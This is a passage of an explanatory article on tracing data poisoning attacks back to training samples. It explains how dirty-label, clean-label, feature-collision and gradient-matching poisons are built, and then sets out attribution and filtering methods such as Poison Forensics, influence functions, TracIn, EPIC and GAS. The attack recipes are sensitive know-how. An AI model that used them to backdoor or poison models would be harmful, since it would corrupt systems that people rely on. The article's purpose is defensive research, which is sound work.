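# Tracing data poisoning attacks to training data through gradients and decision boundaries

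## What it means to trace a poisoning attack

A poisoning attack plants or alters training data so that a machine-learning model trained on it errs in a way the attacker chose. Tracing the attack, also called traceback or attribution, begins when someone sees the trained model fail and suspects poisoning. The aim is to find which of the thousands or millions of training samples caused the failure. One family of methods compares the adjustments that each training sample makes to the model with the adjustment that would produce the observed failure. The other adds, removes or relabels samples and measures how far the model's dividing line between classes moves.

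Data poisoning is a problem because people who train models rarely make all their own data. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways an outsider can exploit this. They can leave corrupted material on the web for a data-collecting bot to pick up, or send it straight to a system that learns from its users, such as a spam filter or a chatbot. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) mentions two cases from outside the laboratory. Microsoft's chatbot Tay picked up offensive statements from the people who talked to it, and a group of extremists submitted pictures of wheeled portable ovens tagged as "Jewish baby strollers" to corrupt Google's image search.

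### Four kinds of attack

In a dirty-label backdoor, the attacker takes ordinary samples, adds a trigger pattern to them, gives them a wrong label and puts them in the training set. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) did this to a traffic-sign detector in *BadNets*, using a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The detector then classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on unmarked signs fell only from 90.0% to 89.3%. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it on it, and the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The attacker in that paper is a contractor who runs the whole training job and so has more control than most poisoners, but it was the planted data that created the backdoor.

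A stop sign labelled "speed limit" looks wrong to anyone who opens the file. A clean-label backdoor avoids this by poisoning only images whose labels are correct. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019), Turner, Tsipras and Mądry first stamped the trigger on unaltered images from the class the attacker wants. Even at 25% poisoning, attack success exceeded 50% for only one class. A model can recognise a bird by its shape, so it doesn't need to rely on the trigger. They fixed this by making each image slightly harder to classify before stamping it, either by blending it towards another class or by adding a small distortion that confuses a separate classifier. A person still sees a bird, but the trigger is now the easiest feature for the model to learn. *Narcissus* (2022) reports a working clean-label backdoor with only 0.05% of the training set poisoned.

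Other attackers need no trigger, because they want one particular input misread and will not touch that input at all. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, start from a target t (say, one photograph of a fish) and an innocent base image b (a dog), and search for the image x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

where f(x) is the list of numbers that the network's second-to-last layer produces for x. The first term brings the poison close to the fish as the network represents it. The second, weighted by β, keeps it looking like the dog, so an honest labeller will mark it "dog". When Shafahi and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a network, a single image of this sort succeeded in all 1,099 trials, and overall accuracy fell by 0.2% on average. When they trained every layer, they needed about 50 poison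 images and succeeded at most 60% of the time.

Average success rates for such targeted attacks can be misleading. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) points out that evaluators usually pick targets at random, which mixes easy targets with hard ones. On inputs that a cleanly trained model classifies with high confidence, the average success rate dropped as low as 47.28% for some target classes.

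The oldest kind, indiscriminate poisoning, aims to make a model worse overall. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) crafted training points that raise the overall test error of the support vector machine, a classifier simpler than a neural network. In Goldblum and colleagues' example, the attacker fills spam with words from legitimate email, and a filter trained on those messages starts discarding legitimate email. Turner and colleagues note that such attacks tend to work only on simpler models, since a large network can memorise the poisoned points without getting worse at anything else. It is also hard for an investigator to know where to start, because no single wrong output stands out as the one the attacker wanted. Traceback research deals mostly with the other three kinds.

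### Loss, gradients and boundaries in a small picture

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into dogs and fish using two measurements per photograph, so each photograph can be plotted as a dot. Dogs lie mostly on the right and fish on the left, and the classifier is a straight line between them. The model's two parameters are the line's tilt and position. The line is the decision boundary, where "dog" and "fish" score equally. A dot's margin is the score of the predicted class minus the score of the runner-up. It is zero on the line and grows as the dot moves away from it.

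The loss measures how badly the current line classifies one labelled dot. It is near zero for a dog far over on the dog side of the line and large for a dog far over on the fish side. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry for each parameter, here the tilt and the position, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter changes. Training repeatedly adjusts the line in the direction that lowers the loss on small batches of dots. A checkpoint is a copy of the tilt and position saved partway through training. Real networks have millions of parameters and complicated boundaries, but the definitions are the same.

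If an attacker adds a dot labelled "dog" deep among the fish, right next to one particular fish, its loss is large, so its gradient is large too, and training rotates the line to put the dot on the dog side. The neighbouring fish ends up on the dog side as well, although it was never in the training set. Shafahi and colleagues measured this rotation in the networks where they retrained only the last layer, and it averaged 23 degrees. When they trained all the layers, the line hardly turned. Instead, the earlier layers changed how they represented the images, which moved the dots.

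### The traceback problem

*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) introduced the standard formulation of the problem. The investigation starts from an attack event, in which the model gave a wrong output yₐ for an input xₐ. The investigator is the model's owner or a trusted third party, and has the model with all its parameters, the training procedure and the complete training set. The investigator then tries to find the poisoned samples responsible for that event.

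In this setting, the attacker may control up to half of the training set, alter that share in any way, and know that a traceback system exists and try to fool it. The attacker cannot interfere with the rest of the training process or see the trained model's parameters. The investigator does not know the type of attack or how many samples were planted. If several attackers have independently poisoned the same model, the investigator must identify only the data behind the observed event. Speed matters little because the damage is already done.

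Tracing assumes that poisoned training data caused the model's wrong output. A model trained on clean data can also give a wrong output, either through an ordinary mistake or because of an evasion attack, in which the attacker alters the input but not the training data. From the input and output alone, these cases look just like a poisoning attack, so investigators have to rule them out before it makes sense to search for poisoned data.

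Other papers ask versions of the same question. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) asks which of a language model's fine-tuning examples are responsible when a prompt triggers backdoored behaviour. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) considers a user who wants to contest an undesirable decision, and asks for the smallest set of training labels that could have caused it.

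Most defences screen the data before anyone has seen an attack. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) lists several, including RONI (Reject On Negative Impact), which removes samples that lower the classifier's accuracy, and methods that look for outliers. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to compute the loss of every image in a set of 50,000 that contained 100 dirty-label poisons. They found about 20 of the poisons among the 300 images with the highest loss. This method is crude but useful, and *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) still describes dirty-label poison as often the easiest kind to screen out.

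A screener has to guess in advance what bad data look like. RONI has almost no evidence to use when a poison image lowers the model's accuracy by 0.2%, and a clean-label sample has no wrong label to detect. After an attack, an investigator can ask whether a sample helped produce a particular output on a particular input, rather than whether the sample is odd. In the traffic-sign case, the investigator would have a photograph of the stop sign with the Post-it on it, which nobody who screened the data ever had. Traceback can't begin until at least one attack has succeeded, but it would still be needed even with a perfect screen because, as Shan and colleagues point out, an attacker can break into the server between screening and training.

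### Responsibility by removal

What does it mean for a sample to be responsible? The usual answer is counterfactual: take the sample out, train again, and see whether the failure goes away. Shan and colleagues turn this into a test for a set of samples. Let F be the model trained on everything, F⁻ the model trained without the set D₁, and ℓ the loss measured against the attacker's output yₐ, so that a low loss means a healthy attack. If

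ℓ(F(xₐ), yₐ) ≥ ℓ(F⁻(xₐ), yₐ)

then the attack does at least as well without D₁, and D₁ is less responsible for it than the data that remain.

The loss on the attack event can be much higher after removing poisoned data than after removing innocent data. For a BadNets-style backdoor on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 50,000 small training images, this loss averaged 0.09 on the original model. Removing an innocent group lowered it to 0.02, while removing a poisoned group raised it to 6.91. The removal was approximated by adjusting the trained model, without retraining. Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the attacker's label, so these losses correspond to probabilities of roughly 91%, 98% and 0.1%.

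Tracing by removal has to limit how many samples are removed, since deleting the entire training set would also end the failure. But the smallest set whose removal ends the failure may not include every planted sample. If an attack needs 50 poisoned samples and the attacker planted 60, removing 11 of them stops the attack but leaves 49 in the training set.

The bigger difficulty is that poisoned samples act together. In the CIFAR-10 test, 10% of the training set, about 5,000 images, carried the yellow square. If one is deleted, the model still learns the same association from the other 4,999, so the failure remains. A test that removes one sample at a time will therefore miss all 5,000. *TraceGuard* (2026), which describes a method for filtering poison out of training data, expresses this group effect as a formula in which a pattern's influence combines the fraction of poisoned samples that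 carry it with the average contribution of those samples. A pattern can therefore succeed because it is frequent, even if each sample contributes almost nothing. Testing every subset is infeasible because 50,000 samples have 2^50,000 subsets.

Shan and colleagues offer some evidence that this matters in practice. They tested the influence function, a classical estimate of the effect of removing one sample, on the same CIFAR-10 backdoor. Fewer than 69% of the samples it flagged were poisoned, and it flagged fewer than 69% of the poisoned samples. They attribute this to the group effect. That is plausible, but they also cite earlier work showing that the influence function is a poor approximation in deep networks generally, and their test does not separate the two explanations.

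Removing a single sample is sometimes enough, as in the one-image attack of Shafahi and colleagues, where the failure depends on one sample and should disappear without it. An investigator cannot know beforehand whether a failure depends on one sample or many, which is why Shan and colleagues group samples by their gradients and test whole groups.

### Samples, contributors and people

An investigator can use the model, the data and the failure itself to work out which samples caused it, but identifying who contributed those samples requires a trustworthy record of where each one came from. Sometimes the training process supplies such a record. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model on data they keep to themselves, so the system deals with identifiable participants from the start. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia,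 Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding the malicious ones.

Gradients and decision boundaries cannot identify the person who poisoned the data. An attacker may have broken into the server of the vendor that supplied the suspect samples, or an anonymous visitor may have uploaded them to the website that hosted them. Shan and colleagues also warn of the "false flag", an event that an attacker crafts to make the traceback system blame an innocent provider. They conclude that assigning blame requires reliable provenance records and that a human should confirm the finding before anyone makes a lasting decision.

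### Counting right and wrong accusations

Precision and recall measure how well a method identifies poisoned samples. Precision is the share of flagged samples that are poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned samples that the method flags. Shan and colleagues report 99.5% precision and 98.9% recall on the CIFAR-10 backdoor. With about 5,000 poisoned images, the method would flag roughly 4,970 images, including 25 clean ones, and miss 55 poisoned ones.

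Recall matters when several parties planted data together and the investigator wants to find all of them. Some misses are harmless, though, because the missed samples contributed little to the attack. In a backdoor attack that used eyeglasses as the trigger, Shan and colleagues removed the poisoned samples their system had missed and ran the attack again, and its success rate fell by 0.08%. Removing an equal number of randomly chosen poisoned samples lowered it by 1.02%.

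A false accusation does more serious harm, because an honest supplier can lose a contract or a reputation, and the 25 innocent images above might come from 25 different people. High precision is also hard to reach when poison is rare. At the poisoning rate in *Narcissus*, a training set of 50,000 contains 25 poisoned samples. A method that catches all 25 and wrongly flags one innocent sample in a thousand will flag 75 samples, two thirds of them innocent.

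Many methods give every sample a score rather than producing a list, and the investigator decides how far down the ranking to go. Going further raises recall and usually lowers precision, and the precision-recall curve plots one against the other. The area under it is 1 when every poisoned sample ranks above every clean one. For a random ranking, the area is about the share of poison in the data, or 0.05 when 5% of the samples are poisoned, so areas from tests with different shares are not directly comparable. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* reports this area along with the precision among the top 10, 25, 50 and 100 samples. For someone about to accuse a supplier, the precision at the top of the ranking is more useful, since the area also depends on the order of samples they would never name.

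## What poisoned samples do to the training gradients

An attacker who can only plant data affects the model through the gradients that the planted samples produce during training, which update the model's parameters. An investigator with the training set and some checkpoints can recompute those gradients and compare them with the gradient of the failure.

### One training step

Write θ for the model's parameters, z for a training sample and e for the attack event, meaning the input xₐ paired with the attacker's output yₐ. The loss ℓ(θ, e) is low when the attack works. In plain stochastic gradient descent, a training step on z alone changes the parameters to

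θ′ = θ − η ∇ℓ(θ, z)

where ∇ℓ is the gradient and η, the step size, is a small positive number. For a small step, the event's loss changes by roughly

ℓ(θ′, e) − ℓ(θ, e) ≈ ∇ℓ(θ, e) · (θ′ − θ) = −η ∇ℓ(θ, e) · ∇ℓ(θ, z)

The dot is an inner product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists. To this approximation, training on z helps the attack only if the two gradients have a positive inner product. Suppose the event is a fish that the attacker wants classified as "dog", and its gradient with respect to the line's tilt and position is (−2, 1). A sample with gradient (−3, 0.5) has an inner product of 6.5 with it, so a step of size 0.01 lowers the event's loss by about 0.065. A sample with gradient (1, −1) has an inner product of −3, so the same step raises the loss by about 0.03.

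*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) tested this approximation on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. Over 100 test images, the predicted and actual changes in loss at each step had a correlation of 0.978. The paper turns the rule into an influence score for each training sample. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, explains the sign of the inner product in the same way.

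It's easier to see what makes two gradients align when training changes only the last layer of a two-class network. Let f again be the second-to-last layer's output for an input, p the probability the model gives to "dog", and y the label, 1 for "dog" and 0 for "fish". The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then (p − y) f, so

∇ℓ(θ, e) · ∇ℓ(θ, z) = (p(e) − y(e)) (p(z) − y(z)) f(e) · f(z)

The attacker wants the fish classified as "dog", so y(e) is 1 and the first factor is negative. The second factor is also negative for any sample labelled "dog", so the product has the same sign as f(e) · f(z). The poison images of Shafahi and colleagues have almost the same f as the target fish, so their gradients align with the event's, even though the attack never computes that alignment. The second factor shrinks towards zero as the model learns the sample, so a poisoned sample may have almost no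 gradient by the end of training even though it harmed the model earlier.

### A whole training run

The drops in the event's loss across all training steps add up exactly to its starting loss minus its final loss. An untrained network with ten classes gives each class a probability of around 10%, so the event's loss starts at about 2.3. In the CIFAR-10 backdoor that Shan and colleagues traced, the final loss was 0.09, so training lowered it by about 2.2. If clean data alone would have left the loss high, the poison must have caused the drop, so its gradients must have aligned with the event's at some point in training.

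This argument leaves out terms of order η², which matter when steps are large. It also assumes that the optimiser moves the parameters straight along the gradient of one sample. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, calls single-sample steps without momentum unrealistic. Real training averages the gradients of a batch, so Garima and colleagues divide each sample's inner product by the batch size b.

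A positive total is also weak evidence about any one sample. Because of the group effect, each backdoor image may add only a tiny amount, and one image can help the attack at one step and hurt it at another. Poison can also work indirectly. If it changes the earlier layers so that the network represents the fish more like a dog, clean dog photographs will then lower the event's loss, and the sum will attribute that drop to them. Alignment is good evidence of a direct effect, but it can miss a sample that mainly changed the effect of other samples.

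### Gradient matching

Alignment could be a mere by-product of a successful attack. The best evidence that it is a cause comes from gradient matching, an attack in which the poisoner deliberately creates the alignment. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, start from the poison that would work best if nobody checked the data: the target image itself with the wrong label. Its gradient equals the event's gradient whatever the parameters are. An attacker who has to keep the labels correct can instead take P images z₁, …, z_P that already belong to class yₐ and make small pixel changes Δᵢ so that

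(1/P) Σ ∇ℓ(θ, zᵢ + Δᵢ) ≈ ∇ℓ(θ, e)

The size of a gradient varies greatly during training, so Geiping and colleagues match only the direction. They maximise the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the gradients point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The attacker does this on one clean, trained model, and the victim then trains a new network from random parameters.

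Geiping and colleagues compared attacks by changing only what the poison was optimised to match. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and an 18-layer network trained from scratch, gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time, while matching the network's internal representation of the target, as Shafahi and colleagues had done, succeeded 1.25% of the time. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs, gradient matching succeeded 80% of the time with 0.05% of the images poisoned.

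They also tracked the alignment while the victim trained. Early on, the average cosine similarity between the event's gradient and the batch gradients was positive with or without poison. It stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data but turned negative on clean data, so ordinary training was working against the attacker. This supports the assumption in the argument above that clean data alone would not have produced the failure.

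Geiping and colleagues prove that if the alignment persists and the steps are small enough, every step lowers the attacker's loss, and training approaches a point where that loss has zero gradient. The experiments are more convincing than the proof, because the attacker arranges the alignment for only one set of parameters, while the proof assumes it at nearly every step. The attacker's loss can also still be high at a point where its gradient is zero.

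The attack aligns the sum of the poison gradients, so an individual poison image may contribute very little, which matters for tracing. Timing also matters. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* used gradient matching to test which targets are hard to poison. It found that a clean model's final confidence in the correct label did not predict a target's difficulty, and that a measure that followed the model's predictions throughout training did better.

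### The size and direction of poisoned gradients

In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, published a few months before *Witches' Brew*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) looked for a feature common to all poisoning attacks. They compared poisoned gradients with clean ones, without using an attack event. For each epoch, or pass through the training data, they averaged the gradients of the poisoned and clean samples separately, then computed the ratio of the two averages' lengths and their cosine similarity.

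The researchers used FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. In one test they overlaid a coat on a dress, kept the label "dress", and added 100 such images to 10,800 clean ones. The poisoned gradients were longer than the clean gradients and pointed against them, with a cosine similarity below zero. The ratio of poisoned to clean gradient length was even larger when they retrained a model that had already learned the clean data, because the clean samples then produced small gradients.

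In the backdoor test, Hong and colleagues put a white square in the corner of 1% of the training images and labelled them "coat". The poisoned gradients were much larger than the clean ones at first, but the difference faded over 20 epochs of retraining, and the cosine similarity ended near zero. The last-layer formula would predict this once the model has learned the trigger. An investigator who has only the final model could therefore miss the strongest evidence of a backdoor.

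Hong and colleagues present large, differently oriented gradients as common to all poisoning, which goes further than their measurements. Their table covers a range of published attacks, but they inferred most of its entries on gradients from how each attack works.

They then tested whether limiting gradients during training would stop the attacks. They used DP-SGD, a training method designed for privacy, which shortens any sample's gradient that exceeds a set length and adds random noise. The results depended heavily on the attack:

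- When the attacker added 40 wrongly labelled samples for every 100 clean ones, the model lost 2.8% of its accuracy in ordinary training and 1.1% with shortened gradients.
- Against a stronger indiscriminate attack, shortening did not help. At one setting the loss of accuracy rose from 17.8% to 21.7%.
- Against a single targeted poison in a model of shopping records, shortening cut the success rate from 46.58% to 9.33%.
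- When the attacker could add several targeted poisons, the success rate stayed above 94%, although the average number needed rose from 1.08 to 5.43.

A single poison needs a large gradient to have much effect, so limiting gradient length weakens it. Several poisons in the same batch can still have a large effect under the limit because their shortened gradients add up. Noise disrupts that sum, but in the same shopping model, enough noise to lower the attack's success rate to 7.14% also reduced the model's accuracy by about three quarters.

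### Effective poison and EPIC

In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) tried different combinations of 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images to find the smallest subset that made the attack succeed. When they trained the network from scratch with gradient-matching poison, that subset was only 8% of the images, or about 40. When they trained only the last layer, using poison made for that setting, it was about 90%. They argue that small pixel changes can rarely imitate the full network's gradient because it has so many entries, whereas the last layer's gradient has far fewer and is easier to match.

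A method that found exactly those 40 images would have a recall of only 8%, yet all its misses would be harmless.

During training, the gradients of effective poisons also move away from those of their labelled class and towards the target's. Each poison starts from a different image and its gradient changes differently, so after a few epochs the poisons' gradients resemble neither each other nor those of the clean images in their class. Yang and colleagues observed this isolation before the model had learned the attack. The gradients of ineffective poisons stayed in larger clusters within their class.

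When Yang and colleagues dropped the samples with the highest loss or the lowest confidence, they removed mostly clean data and left too many effective poisons behind. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that poisons always have unusually large gradients, since a sample with a low loss usually has a small gradient.

Their defence, EPIC (Effective Poison Identification), removes isolated samples while the model trains:

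1. Train normally for a warm-up period, between 10 and 30 epochs when training from scratch.
2. In each class, choose a set of medoids, samples whose gradients best represent the gradients of the others. The medoids make up 10% to 30% of the data.
3. Assign every sample to the medoid with the nearest gradient.
4. Drop each medoid that has no sample assigned to it except itself, continue training, and repeat every few epochs.

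Comparing full gradients would be too slow, so the method uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the last layer's input. Yang and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned. In the table, Bullseye Polytope is an attack that surrounds the target with poison in the network's internal representation, feature collision is the attack by Shafahi and colleagues, and Sleeper Agent is a backdoor attack that uses gradient matching.

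| Attack | Layers trained | Attack success without EPIC | Attack success with EPIC | Accuracy without EPIC | Accuracy with EPIC |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gradient matching | All, from scratch | 45% | 1% | 94.95% | 90.26% |
| Sleeper Agent | All, from scratch | 78.54% | 11.55% | 94.42% | 88.28% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Last only | 86% | 1% | 94.69% | 94.80% |
| Feature collision | Last only | 40% | 0% | 94.68% | 94.81% |
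| Bullseye Polytope | All, from a trained model | 80% | 0% | 92.24% | 92.38% |

DP-SGD, which Hong and colleagues had used, also cut the success rate of gradient matching attacks to 2%, but accuracy fell to 80.71%, so EPIC was clearly the better defence in this comparison. EPIC might fail against an attacker who makes poisons with similar gradients, so that they form a cluster. Yang and colleagues expect such an attack to take a lot of computation and be less effective, but they did not test it. They leave one version, in which the attacker chooses the starting images carefully, for future work.

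EPIC is much weaker as a way of accusing anyone, because effective poisons are so rare. The training data has about 40 of them among 49,500 clean images. Dropping just 1% of the clean images, or about 495, may be acceptable for a safer model, but if every dropped image led to an accusation, more than nine in ten accusations would be false.

### Unusual gradients and aligned gradients

Later tests confirmed that filtering out isolated samples also removes many clean ones. Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, ran EPIC on data with small minority groups, including a set of celebrity portraits in which blond men are rare. EPIC removed samples from the rarest group at about the same rate as poison, so an investigator can't treat isolation alone as proof of poisoning. On the portraits, the lowest accuracy for any group was 54.8% when they prevented EPIC from removing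 minority samples and 40.5% when they let it run normally. Overall accuracy was about 94% in both cases, so checking it alone would not have revealed the difference.

De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024), in *Have You Poisoned My Data?*, retested EPIC by training only the last layer on 500 images, none of which had been used to train the earlier layers. Attack success was still zero, but accuracy fell from 89.45% to between 70% and 74%, and to between 16% and 33% at the most aggressive setting. They say the original results differed because Yang and colleagues used the same full training set for both stages. With only 50 images per class, many clean images probably have no close neighbour either.

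An unusual gradient, one that differs from those of other training samples, is a reason to suspect a sample, and anyone can measure it before an attack. An aligned gradient, one that points the same way as the gradient of a particular attack event, is a reason to attribute that event to the sample. A sample can have one kind of gradient without the other. A picture of a blond man may have a very unusual gradient that is unrelated to a misread stop sign, while a backdoor image among 5,000 similar ones may have a gradient much like its neighbours' and still push the model towards the attacker's output.

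Later work also distinguished effective from ineffective poison. De Gaspari and colleagues found that many feature-collision poisons failed, while nearly all their gradient-matching poisons worked. They measured how close a sample had come to the target's class, rather than how far it had moved from its own, and used statistics from inside the network instead of gradients. With this defence, the same attacks succeeded between 1.19% and 5.56% of the time, with almost no loss of accuracy. *HINT* (2023), another defence, repeats the finding about isolated poison, but it slightly alters samples chosen by their estimated influence rather than dropping the isolated ones.

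Gradient alignment also implicates some clean samples. Like the poisoned samples, clean dog photographs teach the model to answer "dog", so some of their gradients will align with the gradient for a fish misclassified as a dog. A positive inner product at one checkpoint is therefore too common to show that a sample is poisoned, and an investigator has to measure how much each sample contributed over the course of training.

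## Scoring each training sample against the attack

An influence score estimates how much one training sample contributed to one output of the model, here the attacker's output yₐ on the input xₐ. An investigator can score every training sample and inspect the highest-scoring ones first. Some scores use only the finished model, while others also use checkpoints from the training run. The best-known scores of both kinds wrongly rate a sample as unimportant once the model has learned it well, and models often learn successful poison very well.

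### Influence functions

Retraining the model without each sample in turn would show the effect of every deletion, but for CIFAR-10 that would take 50,000 training runs. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) estimates those effects from the trained model by calculating how the best parameters would shift if one sample counted slightly more or less.

Let θ̂ be the parameters that minimise the average loss over all n training samples, and let H be the Hessian, the table of that average loss's second derivatives. Adding a small weight ε to sample z shifts the best parameters by about −ε H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ̂, z). Each sample has a weight of 1/n to begin with, so deleting z amounts to setting ε to −1/n. The predicted rise in the event's loss after the deletion is then

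I(z, e) = (1/n) ∇ℓ(θ̂, e) · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ̂, z)

A large positive score means that deleting z should weaken the attack. Without H⁻¹, the score would be the same inner product of gradients that describes a single training step.

The Hessian measures how sharply the training loss curves as the parameters move, and multiplying by its inverse divides by that curvature. Suppose that for the line between dogs and fish, the curvature is 10 for the tilt and 0.1 for the position. A gradient of (1, 0) then becomes (0.1, 0), and a gradient of (0, 1) becomes (0, 10). Turning the line would raise the loss on many of the other dots, so one sample can barely change the tilt. Shifting the line would raise their loss much less, so one sample can move it a long way. Koh and Liang call this limit on a sample's effect the "resistance" of the other training points.

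They also tested leaving out the inverse Hessian, using a linear classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Every training image of a 7 then appeared to help the model recognise a particular test image of a 7. Including the inverse Hessian showed that many of those training images were harmful, because they looked very different from the test image.

The formula assumes that training has reached the exact minimum and that the loss is smooth and bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point. Koh and Liang tested it under these conditions on a linear classifier for all ten digits. They chose a misclassified image and found the 500 training images with the largest scores, then deleted each of those 500 images separately and retrained. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual ones.

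Neural networks break these assumptions. Their loss is not bowl-shaped and, as Garima and colleagues point out, people rarely train them close to an exact minimum, which is one reason influence functions can be fragile in deep networks. The Hessian is also enormous, with a trillion entries for a million parameters. Koh and Liang approximate H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ̂, e) once, without writing out H, and then take one inner product per training sample.

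None of this solves the group effect, since the formula still estimates what happens when one sample disappears and all its near-copies stay.

### Representer points

The representer point method is cheaper because it looks only at the network's last layer and treats everything before it as fixed. Its score is

R(z, e) = −(1/2λn) (∂ℓ/∂a) f(z) · f(e)

where f is the second-to-last layer's output, a is the raw score that the network gives to z's own label, and λ is the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. The derivative ∂ℓ/∂a equals the probability of z's label minus 1, so it is negative. A sample therefore scores highly if the network represents it like the event and has not yet fully learned its label.

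This method also requires an exact minimum of the loss, at least for the last layer. Garima and colleagues note that reaching one takes extra training and produces a slightly different model, so the scores may not accurately reflect the original. The method has no clear way to trace influence through the earlier layers, which is a serious gap when poison works by changing how those layers represent images.

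### TracIn and its checkpoints

Influence functions ask how the model would differ if the training set were different. As *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* points out, TracIn, the method of Garima and colleagues, instead keeps the training set fixed and follows the parameters through time. It adds up the predicted drops in the event's loss over every training step t whose batch contained z:

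TracIn(z, e) = (1/b) Σₜ ηₜ ∇ℓ(θₜ, e) · ∇ℓ(θₜ, z)

Here b is the batch size and ηₜ the step size. Computing this sum requires the parameters at every step and a record of every batch, which would mean replaying the whole training run. The checkpoint version, TracInCP, uses k saved copies of the model and scores every sample at each of them:

TracInCP(z, e) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇ℓ(θᵢ, e) · ∇ℓ(θᵢ, z), for i = 1, …, k

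The investigator needs the k checkpoints, their step sizes and the complete training set, but not the order of the batches. The method doesn't require inverting a Hessian, and the model need not have reached a minimum. The method computes one gradient per sample per checkpoint, so 50,000 samples and 10 checkpoints take 500,000 gradients. The checkpoints can also take up a lot of storage, about half a gigabyte each for a model with 125 million parameters at four bytes per parameter. To save computation, Garima and colleagues sometimes used only the last layer's gradients, or compressed each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers.

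*Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimate less accurate, so it matters which ones the investigator has. Garima and colleagues recommend checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily, because the loss fluctuates too much at the very start and the gradients are tiny after training has converged. On a handwritten-digit network, one checkpoint from the middle of training agreed better with the step-by-step scores than the last checkpoint. Different checkpoints can also pick out different samples. On CIFAR-10, the 30th checkpoint found more mislabelled deer and frogs, while the 150th found more mislabelled trucks.

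To compare TracInCP with older scores, Garima and colleagues gave wrong labels to 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images and scored every image against itself. More than 80% of the mislabelled images appeared in the top fifth of TracInCP's ranking, compared with less than half for influence functions and representer points. This is a good result for cleaning data, but weak evidence that TracInCP can trace attacks. The inner product of a gradient with itself is its squared length, so a method does well on this test by finding samples with large gradients. Mislabelled images tend to have large gradients because they are hard to learn, but a backdoor image may be very easy to learn and so have a small one.

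Garima and colleagues found that misclassified training samples, which had large gradients, ranked near the top or bottom by influence for many different test examples. They filtered these samples out to see a clearer pattern. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) also mentions that TracIn can overestimate the influence of outliers with very large gradients.

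### The low-loss penalty

The reverse error matters more to an investigator. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, show that these scores all underrate samples with a low loss. By the chain rule, a sample's gradient is a product:

∇ℓ(θ, z) = (∂ℓ/∂a) · (∂a/∂θ)

where a is now the network's raw output for z. The term ∂a/∂θ describes how that output depends on the parameters, and ∂ℓ/∂a describes how much the loss would change if the output changed. In the two-class case, ∂ℓ/∂a is the factor p − y, which shrinks as the model learns the sample. For a sample labelled "dog", it goes from −0.5 when the model gives "dog" a probability of 50% to −0.001 at 99.9%, a 500-fold drop.

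Influence functions, representer points and both versions of TracIn multiply by ∂ℓ/∂a, so their scores shrink with it. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the low-loss penalty. They prove that for a model with a single output and the usual losses, a sample with a lower loss always has a smaller ∂ℓ/∂a, but there are exceptions with more classes.

The penalty is especially likely to affect poisoned samples. A trigger is easy to learn, and each backdoor image in a batch helps the model learn it for all the others, so their losses can drop sharply early in training. That would explain why the backdoor gradients that Hong and colleagues measured shrank.

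Hammoudeh and Lowd built a deliberately easy test to see how bad the problem is. They added 150 handwritten zeros from the MNIST digit dataset, labelled "airplane", to the 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images of frogs and airplanes. Networks trained without the zeros showed no strong bias toward either label when given MNIST digits, but those trained with them classified every zero in the test set as an airplane. The added zeros were clearly responsible, and a person could pick them out at a glance.

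Across 30 networks, none of the four methods consistently ranked the training zeros among the five most influential samples for a zero from the test set. Influence functions ranked frogs highest, although the output to be explained was "airplane". During training, the zeros' median loss was often several orders of magnitude below that of the photographs, and the length of their gradients closely followed their loss.

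### GAS and layer-by-layer scoring

The remedy is to compare only the directions of the gradients. Suppose the event's gradient is (1, 0), a clean sample's gradient is (4, 3), and a well-learned poisoned sample's gradient is (0.1, 0). The inner products with the event are 4 for the clean sample and 0.1 for the poison, so TracInCP would rank the clean sample far higher. Dividing by the lengths of the sample gradients, 5 and 0.1, gives cosine similarities of 4/5 = 0.8 for the clean sample and 0.1/0.1 = 1 for the poison, which reverses the ranking.

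Hammoudeh and Lowd apply this at every checkpoint and call the result GAS, for gradient aggregated similarity. Leaving out a constant that does not affect the ranking, it is

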